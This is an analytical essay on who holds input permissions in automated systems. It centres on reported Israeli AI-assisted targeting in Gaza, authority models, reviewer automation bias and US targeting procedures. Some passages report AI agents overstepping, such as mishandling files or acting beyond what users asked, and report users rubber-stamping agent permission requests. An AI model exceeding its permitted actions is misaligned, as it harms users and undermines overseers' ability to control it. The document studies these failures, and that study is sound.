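# Who Should Be Allowed to Put Inputs into Automated Systems with Serious Consequences

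## What an input permission is, and a case where it decided who was attacked

An *input permission* is the right to add or change something that an automated system acts on. An organisation can grant this right expressly, or it can fail to block people from exercising it. For example, a border computer flags every traveller on a watchlist, and a bank's software blocks payments to the names on a sanctions list. The people who enter the names may hold junior posts, and a statute or chain of command may formally reserve the decision for somebody else. But if the system acts on nearly every entry and the people further along check little, whoever makes the entry has a large influence on the outcome. Armed forces, watchlist agencies, financial regulators and software projects must all decide who holds input permissions. So must companies that run AI agents, which are AI models that take actions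 through software tools, often without a person approving each step.

The war in Gaza offers an unusually clear, though disputed, example. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, described how the Israeli military picked people to bomb in the weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous. One said that whenever the pace of killings slowed, officers added more people to software that detected when a marked person came home. He said that one day he added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect he thought it was a serious decision, and he said that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

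### From a label to a strike

The tracking software was one link in a *pipeline*, a chain of automated and human steps that turns an input into an action. Lavender, the program that produced the names, learned from data on people whom Israeli intelligence already regarded as members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched the rest of Gaza's population for people who resembled them. Human Rights Watch (2024), working from a presentation that an Israeli intelligence officer gave in February 2023, identified the technique as positive unlabeled learning, in which a program receives a small set of people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled population to search. If someone in the small set is wrongly labelled, the program can pick out other people because they share that person's traits. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the military's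 data scientists, said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the examples. The data scientists therefore controlled this input, though Abraham's account does not give their rank.

Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The program calculated the ratings from phone data, contacts, photographs and other material that Israeli surveillance had gathered, and no officer typed them in. An error in that material could raise a person's rating. Sources told Abraham that the program had picked out relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

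A rating can harm someone only after a person chooses the score above which people count as targets. The head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a university audience in 2023 that his people ranked the results and set the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that in the war, on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. The list held 37,000 people at its peak, but B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold, and that a lower threshold added police officers and civil defence staff. So officers set the threshold, but nobody has said publicly how senior an officer had to be.

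About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged nine in ten to be affiliated with Hamas. Because of that result, the army let officers adopt the lists wholesale, with no duty to look at the intelligence behind a name. A random sample of 300 would estimate a true rate of 90% to within three or four percentage points, but this sample measured only the list produced by that day's threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, and the share of mistakes among them is presumably higher. The officers do not describe a new sample being taken after each change. Even if the error rate had stayed at 10%, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing, and a batch of 1,200 would contain about 120.

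Lavender's list identified people for the military to attack. To determine where and when, the military used tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and automatically alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered the family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Names were copied into the programs from the target lists. The first several thousand came from categories that seem to have been set by policy: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Some weeks later, by one account, everyone Lavender had marked was added. The officer who added 1,200 people entered them into these tracking programs, and Abraham's source said that relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to enter.

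A person did look at each case. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the required check was whether the target was male, because the armed groups have no women and a woman on the list was probably an error by the program. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, got through dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake passed this check as easily as a real fighter. Abraham places the check before the alert, so nobody had to confirm the man's identity again when he came home.

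The remaining question was who else was in the house. Two sources said that the army had fixed in advance how many civilians an attack on a junior militant could kill, though one put the limit at 15 and the other at 20. B. recalled that it dropped to five, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. Unlike the names, this limit came from the military leadership. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in The New York Times, describes an order that the leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers could sometimes endanger five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. On 5 November, the leadership began to require special permission for strikes that endangered more than ten civilians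 when the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat.

If the expected deaths fell within the limit, the air force could strike. Three of the officers said that, to save expensive bombs, it attacked junior targets with unguided ones, which brought down the whole house.

### What the military denies, and what others have found

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian, which published a parallel report. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that being listed in it did not make someone a confirmed operative whom the military could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said that commanders must weigh the military advantage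 of each strike against the expected civilian harm, and that it does not make these assessments by category. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with what its own officers had told audiences. The Unit 8200 lecture described a tool that rated people by their likeness to known militants, and the speaker said the military first used it in 2021, though that does not establish how it was used in 2023. The passage about directives is harder to dispute, because the officers were describing practice, and a directive can require an independent examination even if a unit under pressure only listens for a man's voice. The IDF's statement does not address the adding of names to a tracking program, which is the central act in this case.

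Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm any other technical detail of it. It also could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or what other intelligence it combined them with. It still objected that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, whereas a program that rates a whole population creates the opposite presumption. It also said that phone location cannot establish that a particular person is in a particular house, and that forces violate the laws of war if they act on the output without sufficient scrutiny and civilians come to harm. Human Rights Watch did not class the tools as autonomous weapons, because a human makes and carries out the decision to attack separately from the software.

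In December 2024 two large newspaper investigations gave more detail. Kingsley and his colleagues at the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Practice varied by unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. These are the orders governing when, against whom and on whose authority a force may use violence.

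Dwoskin (2024) reported a similar loosening of checks in the Washington Post article *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. Two people told the newspaper that the military had at first required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut the requirement to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. The Post reported that vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours, which is a reason to treat B.'s 20 seconds as one officer's figure for one class of target.

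Abraham's sources also give timelines that are hard to reconcile. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that the army approved wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war and widened the tracking lists after that. The only source for the 1,200 entries is one anonymous officer. His account reflects badly on him, which makes it slightly more credible but does not corroborate it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concedes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

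*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice film festival in September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), it draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel as well as on earlier reporting. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* noted that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. The film has many more witnesses than the six in the reporter's first account, but it is not an independent test of that account because the same reporter made both.

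### Whose decision it was

Even if the officer told the truth, it is unclear whether he decided anything. In *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) answers a similar charge by arguing that the film mistakes a partial view of the targeting chain for the whole. He argues that intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs into operational decisions and "not the decisions themselves". This is a fair warning about witnesses, since an intelligence officer sees his own screen and may know little of what a commander later weighed. But whether the officer in effect made the decision depends on what the later steps removed. If B. described those steps correctly, they removed women and households with too many civilians in them, and very little else.

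In the opinion piece *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) instead places responsibility higher up the chain of command. He retells an exchange from about 48 hours into the war, first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the general answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. On this account, the officer who topped up the tracker was meeting a demand from the very top, and his remark about high levels understates his superiors' responsibility. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made a related point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, where he attributed the way forces use such systems to "human decisions".

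These readings are largely compatible. The leadership wanted volume and set the civilian limit that made it possible, but a junior officer chose the 1,200 people. For them and their families, his choice mattered at least as much as the general order. Economists distinguish formal authority (the recognised right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what an organisation does). The officer seems to have had a good deal of real authority without formal authority.

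### Nomination, approval and the permission to enter

An input permission can be a right that somebody granted or one that nobody blocked. The officer mentioned no regulation that entitled him to add 1,200 people in a day, but he had access and the software accepted the names. Someone reading the military's formal rules could have missed this permission, because it existed only in what the software let him do. Permissions also differ in size. Permission to enter one name with a written reason is much smaller than permission to paste in a thousand with no reason given, even if both use the same login and screen.

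A *nomination* puts forward a person, object or record for a pipeline to act on, subject to later checks. According to the Post's sources, the older Israeli procedure used nominations. An analyst confirmed a finding with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to agree that a strike would comply with international law before the target entered the "target bank", the military's standing list. An analyst who proposed a bad target could therefore expect somebody to stop it. Without those checks, the same input is no longer a nomination and is close to an order.

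*Approval* is the agreement an input or an action needs before it can go ahead, and the *approval level* is the rank or office that must give it. The input and the action can each have an approval level. In Gaza, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike that endangered up to 20 civilians, and decisions on strikes that endangered more went to senior generals or sometimes to politicians. (A general in the US-led campaign against ISIS recalled that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.) If the officer's account is right, the entry into the tracker had no approval level, a gap that an organisation will miss if it checks only who approves the action.

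### Five kinds of input

The word "input" suggests a name typed into a box. The Gaza pipeline took in other things as well, and different people controlled them.

*Items to act on* are the names themselves or, in other pipelines, the accounts, vehicles or parcels. Each entry affects one case, so the permission to add them is easy to understand and fairly easy to limit by number or category. The danger is bulk entry, where one person adds more cases than anyone downstream can examine.

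*Factual records* describe those items: a phone number, a home address, a family tie. In a pipeline that follows phones to houses, the record determines where the bomb falls, though nobody who edits an address thinks of it as choosing a target. A record can also change an outcome without anyone editing it, because it can go out of date. B. said that the most common mistake involved a target who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who then died in his place. Six officers told the Times that the military's databases sometimes held outdated information.

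*Thresholds and settings* apply to every case at once. An officer who lowers the threshold for Lavender's ratings may add thousands of people to the list without typing a name. Similarly, raising the preset limit on civilian deaths from five to 20 makes a whole class of houses available for attack without any new intelligence about the people inside. Because a setting usually looks like a technical detail, an organisation that guards its list of names may leave the settings to whoever runs the software.

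*Instructions* tell people or software how to treat everything else. Examples are the order of 7 October and the understanding, a couple of weeks later, that officers should treat Lavender's rating of a man more or less as an order and need not ask how the program had reached it. A setting supplies a value that the designer made room for, whereas an instruction can change what such values are used for. The change in how officers treated Lavender turned a high rating from a reason to investigate a man into a reason to bomb him. Military instructions normally come from a known superior at a known time, which is how the Times could date one of them to the minute. Any sentence that reaches an AI agent may be an instruction, and the agent has to work out who it came from.

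*Training data* acts earliest and is the hardest to trace. When data scientists counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, possibly before the war began, they changed the ratings of people they had never heard of, without selecting any of them. An officer looking at a rating of, say, 85 could not have told which labels had produced it. A wrong label keeps producing names until someone finds it and retrains the program, so striking one wrong name off the list removes only that person from danger.

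## How supplying the input can amount to making the decision

People who hold the right to decide often approve whatever their subordinates send them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic explanation. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, doing so will usually make the superior worse off. The subordinate therefore gains real authority over the decision, even though the superior keeps the formal authority.

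### When the superior does not know the facts

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among at least three projects that look identical at first. Some would do serious damage, so neither would pick one blindly. Each then investigates. The superior has probability *E* of learning how all the projects would turn out, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Anyone who fails learns nothing. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project that suits her best. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends the project that suits him best. She accepts it, because her alternatives are a blind guess or no project.

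The subordinate therefore in effect decides whenever he has the facts and she lacks them, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If e is 0.9 and E is 0.6, he decides in 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of cases. If E is instead 0.05, he decides in 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of them, even though her right to overrule him is the same.

How much she loses by this depends on how closely their interests match. Aghion and Tirole write B for the value of her favourite project to her, and α for the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite. Before subtracting anything for her time, she expects to gain EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.5, this is 0.78B when E is 0.6 and about 0.48B when E is 0.05.

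E is partly the superior's own choice. She investigates until the burden of a little more attention equals its likely benefit. With one subordinate, that point satisfies (1 − αe)B = g′(E), where g′ is that burden. With m subordinates doing similar work, the burden depends on her total attention, so the condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). If e stays the same, the left side does not change with m, so neither does mE, the total attention she divides among them. A superior who learns the facts 60% of the time with one subordinate therefore learns them only 5% of the time with twelve, and the subordinates' share of decisions rises from 36% to 85.5%. The shift is even larger in the full model, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often works harder to learn the facts, which raises e.

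Urgency has a similar effect. In a variant of the model, the superior can start investigating only after the proposal arrives, and delay costs money. The less time she has, the sooner she stops checking, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not check at all. Aghion and Tirole also see benefits in this, since an overloaded superior cannot stifle initiative and people with local knowledge may choose well without her.

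The model fits a target list or watchlist less well in one respect. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project does not harm the superior, whereas acting on a wrong name may do only harm. But a commander who expects most names to be right, and cannot tell which are wrong, may still prefer acting on all of them to acting on none.

### When the approver can only accept or refuse

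Better information would not always return the decision to the person who approves. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied how voters who know exactly what they are voting on can still end up with a result far from what most of them want. An official, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget, proposes a figure. The voters can accept or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official does not control.

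In a hypothetical district, the median voter wants to spend $10 million and minds overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, she will accept anything up to $12 million, so the superintendent asks for $12 million. The superintendent can ask for $16 million if the fallback is $4 million, and $20 million if the schools would otherwise get nothing. The worse the fallback, the more the person making the proposal can obtain. This power disappears only when the fallback is at or above what the median voter wants. Oregon law set each school district's fallback at a figure based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. If the model is right, some superintendents had far more power than others because of what their districts had spent some 60 years earlier.

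*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) similarly concluded that a person who controls only a committee's agenda can, in some circumstances, control its decision. The study left open how broad those circumstances are.

A reviewer working through a queue of entries is like the Oregon voter. He can refuse a name, a payment or a command, but usually he cannot replace it with a better one. Refusing would also have left officers in Gaza short of targets while their superiors demanded more, and it can halt a programmer's work until somebody finds another way. So a reviewer may approve an entry he knows is doubtful.

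### Input power and the pass-through rate

To measure the influence of the person who makes an entry, compare what happens with the entry and without it. *Input power* is the difference between two probabilities:

input power = P(action if entered) − P(action if not entered)

The *pass-through rate*, the share of entries that are followed by the action, estimates only the first of these probabilities. If a bank clerk lists an account that another department has already listed, the software blocks the account and the clerk's entry counts as passing through, but his input power is zero. Input power is close to the pass-through rate when nobody else would have made the entry, as may have been true of many of the 1,200 people the Israeli officer said he added to a tracking program.

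Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 entries a day, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80 of the wrong entries when they spend ten minutes on each entry, but only five when they spend 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer reported giving each target.

| | Ten minutes per entry | 20 seconds per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per day | 167 hours | 5.6 hours |
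| Wrong entries caught | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Pass-through rate, all entries | 92% | 99.5% |
| Pass-through rate, wrong entries | 20% | 95% |

The careful review would take 21 people an eight-hour day, and the quick one would take one person most of a day. The two overall rates differ by only 7.5 percentage points. But a person who enters a wrong name has an input power of 0.95 under the quick review and 0.20 under the careful one, if no action would have followed without the entry.

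A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose the people making the entries become more careful, so that only ten of the 1,000 are wrong. The ten-minute reviewers, still catching 80% of errors, now reject eight entries and approve 99.2%, almost the same rate as the 20-second reviewers had. Likewise, an agency that rejects few of the names put forward for a watchlist is not necessarily rubber-stamping them. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can also mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole note, a subordinate who expects a refusal does not make the proposal, so even a very strict reviewer may reject almost nothing.

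To tell careful review from careless review, an investigator needs some entries she already knows are wrong. In several recent experiments, researchers planted errors for this purpose.

### What reviewers catch

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the AI company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex. However, most of the requested commands are presumably safe, so users who read each request carefully might approve just as many.

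The company's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

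Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files, so ordinary users may do better. But the stakes stayed low throughout, so they do not obviously explain the decline during a session. Part of that decline may occur because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

People can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. When researchers questioned 16 users of AI agents for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A tool that treats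 each approval as a sign of growing trust could therefore widen an agent's permissions even when the user's trust has not grown.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because many prompts give the reviewer little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. One such command ran a setup script and looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the approval designs of several products and found that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, was also among the least informative. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a prompt like this keeps E low however hard the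 user tries.

Other experiments test people who must decide whether to accept an AI model's answer. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave report three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong ones on others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* quotes Shaw as saying that about 80% of those who opened the chat followed its advice when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

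Professional training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarised a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

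Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

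Even a reviewer who notices an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right. An organisation that counts the doubts its reviewers record could overestimate how many errors those reviewers stop.

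### Where review changes the outcome

How closely the same kind of case is checked can vary greatly with the reviewer's time and instructions. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, companies that buy old debts request a default judgment when the person they are suing does not respond. Court staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The court had rejected none of them on the requirements in the audit, although six had defects that should have ruled out judgment, such as an expired time limit for suing. Even a perfect reviewer would have approved 86 of the 92, or 93%, so the court's approval rate would not have revealed the problem.

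Worledge and colleagues then gave cases from the same court to 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Students working without AI rejected eight of the 11 cases that had such a defect and wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had none. Students who could use an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages from the files rejected nine of the 11 and wrongly rejected 9% of the others. Eleven cases are too few to give a precise rate, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement over the court came from the extra time, the checklist, or knowing that researchers were watching. The court also handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so spending ten minutes on each instead of four would increase the work from about 2,000 hours to 5,000.

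People also refuse many requests when an AI agent asks them about everyday actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of those seven and let through 94% of the necessary ones. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. These participants saw 18 requests, each describing the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers might see more than 50 technical commands.

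Reducing the number of requests did not improve Yan's results, however. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unwanted action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan's experiment cannot confirm this because each person's rules determined which requests they saw.

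Reviewers also resist wrong advice more often when they examine the evidence themselves. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve readings, one for every ten wrong predictions, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded pathologists' estimates before and after they saw AI advice. Pathologists abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate among wrong recommendations alone must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

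In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also had people commit to an answer first. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians who had done the same task three years earlier. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials included in the comparison. Overall, the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians, and they responded more to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was an AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to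 defer to anyone. The experiment also does not reproduce combat, although the researchers think early reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds per target were probably wrong.

A reviewer can make outcomes worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Some judges outperform such tools, but the review also found evidence that racial bias may explain some departures from their recommendations. The evidence from hiring is more favourable to people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that human recruiters produced lists with less gender bias than the AI did alone, and that more human deliberation gave fairer results. Those recruiters could search the database for other candidates, which a reviewer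 who can only accept or refuse cannot do.

Organisations can also change what reviewers see and what they gain by being right. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. In three cases, the advice contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light warning for each case, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments were far more likely to override wrong advice when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, though wrong advice still lowered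 their accuracy. Most real reviewers get no such feedback, since the person who approves a wrong entry may never learn that it was wrong.

People are probably also less likely to refuse when refusing makes more work for them. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. A user who rejects a plan can ask for a different one before the agent has done any work, whereas a user who refuses a command halfway through a task may have to sort out what was left unfinished. Plans are also easier to understand than shell commands, and people may disagree with more of them.

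## How military targeting separates nominating, checking and approving

An officer in the US armed forces who wants something attacked normally has to go through several other offices first. Under the standard procedure, one office proposes a target, intelligence agencies check the facts about it, and a general or admiral, advised by a lawyer, decides whether attacking it would be lawful and useful. *Target Development Standards* (CJCSI 3370.01B), a 2016 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out the details, though a newer edition may have replaced it.

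### From a suspicion to an approved target

Suppose an analyst at a US headquarters suspects that a warehouse holds missile parts. She begins with a *target development nomination*, a request for the command responsible for the area to study the building as a possible target. Any armed service, government agency or combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in one region or field) may submit one. Letting so many organizations nominate targets does little harm as long as the later checks work, because a nomination at this stage commits nobody to an attack.

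Staff record the warehouse in a shared database and collect more information about it. An independent reviewer then checks whether the file is complete and properly documented. If it isn't, the reviewer returns it to the analyst with detailed comments. If it is, the warehouse becomes a *candidate target*.

The next step, *vetting*, checks whether the facts in the file are right. The command sends the file to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with maps and images. The agencies consider nine elements, including the building's location, its function, its importance to the enemy and the sources behind these claims. An agency that agrees with the description votes to concur. It can concur with comments if it finds minor errors or has something to add. If it disagrees, it votes to nonconcur and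 must give its reasons. If it has no relevant expertise or intelligence, it abstains.

The agencies vote only on whether the description is accurate, so an agency that thinks an attack would be unwise cannot vote against the target for that reason. No one may alter the intelligence during the session. If an agency does not reply, the command may not record its silence as an abstention. It must record its attempts to get a vote and tell the officer who validates the target that the agency did not vote.

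These votes are advisory, and the commander may skip vetting altogether, although the Joint Chiefs recommend against this and warn that it may significantly increase his risk. The rules on vetting set no minimum number of concurring votes, so a candidate target can apparently go forward with one agency in favour and three abstaining. They also do not stop an agency from voting on a target it nominated. A strict *separation of duties*, under which the person who makes an entry may not also approve it, would prevent this.

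Four votes can also catch fewer errors than expected if the agencies rely on the same information. If each agency had a 30% chance of missing an error and worked independently, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). But if they all look up the warehouse in the same outdated database, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance that all four miss it could be close to 30%.

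In the next step, *validation*, an officer decides whether attacking the warehouse would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. The commander of the joint force is responsible for this decision but can delegate it to another general or admiral, typically the head of operations. A legal adviser makes a recommendation on the laws of war and any restrictions. The warehouse officially becomes a target only if the officer validates it.

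The command then puts the warehouse on its joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on when or how forces may attack it. Each restriction comes with a note of who imposed it, why, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Protected places such as hospitals and schools belong on a separate no-strike list. Being on the joint target list makes the warehouse valid for planning, but does not authorise anyone to bomb it.

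A unit that wants the warehouse bombed must nominate it again, this time for attack. A board combines and ranks the nominations from different units, and a senior board approves the final list. Officers also validate the target a second time, because the rules of engagement or the number of civilians nearby may have changed. "Nomination" therefore covers both the analyst's permission to propose anything, but only for study, and the unit's permission to request an attack on a target from a list that others have already checked.

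The intelligence agencies can vet only a limited number of targets, so the Joint Chiefs ask each command to submit about 20 per session and to allow ten working days for the answers. A command can submit more if it gives a reason. If it expects to strike soon, it can request an answer within 48 hours, but it must explain why, and the phrase "operational necessity" alone is not enough. Commanders may also adapt validation and listing to their timetable, provided that authorised officers still make the decisions.

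### Who may approve the strike

Rules of engagement can require a further approval before a strike. They may forbid attacks on certain kinds of target, state how sure an officer must be of the target's identity, or reserve a decision for a higher rank. In US campaigns, that rank has often depended on how many civilians were likely to die. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, The New York Times reported that July, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. In the later campaign against ISIS, the limit was lower, at 15, but the decision was made one level down, by the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

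Rumsfeld's record alone does not prove that he approved strikes carelessly. But if he would have approved any strike proposed to him, the threshold only delayed strikes.

Other rules set how certain officials must be before a strike. For strikes on suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones, Barack Obama's administration required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Human Rights Watch (2017) objected when Donald Trump's first administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" and stopped requiring top officials to approve individual attacks. The administration kept the near-certainty standard for civilians, but that standard is less protective than it appears if officers are less sure who is in the building.

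In 2025, Trump's second administration moved more decisions down the chain of command. According to CBS News, under Joe Biden the Joint Staff and the executive branch vetted planned airstrikes, and military lawyers reviewed whether the intended targets were lawful. CBS reported that commanders around the world had received a directive easing the limits on strikes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the story with the word "Correct". L'Orient Today dates the change to 11 February 2025 and quotes a White House spokesman who blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" for keeping the armed forces from doing their job.

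Hegseth also fired the most senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, as The Intercept (2025) reported. Commanders still have legal advisers, but the firings may make those advisers slower to object to a target.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, more than a dozen current and former national security personnel said the administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force, broadened the categories of target, and ended a Pentagon programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. A lower authorisation level lets a less senior officer approve the same strike. Broader target categories affect the earlier validation step, where officers can accept nominations they would previously have had to reject.

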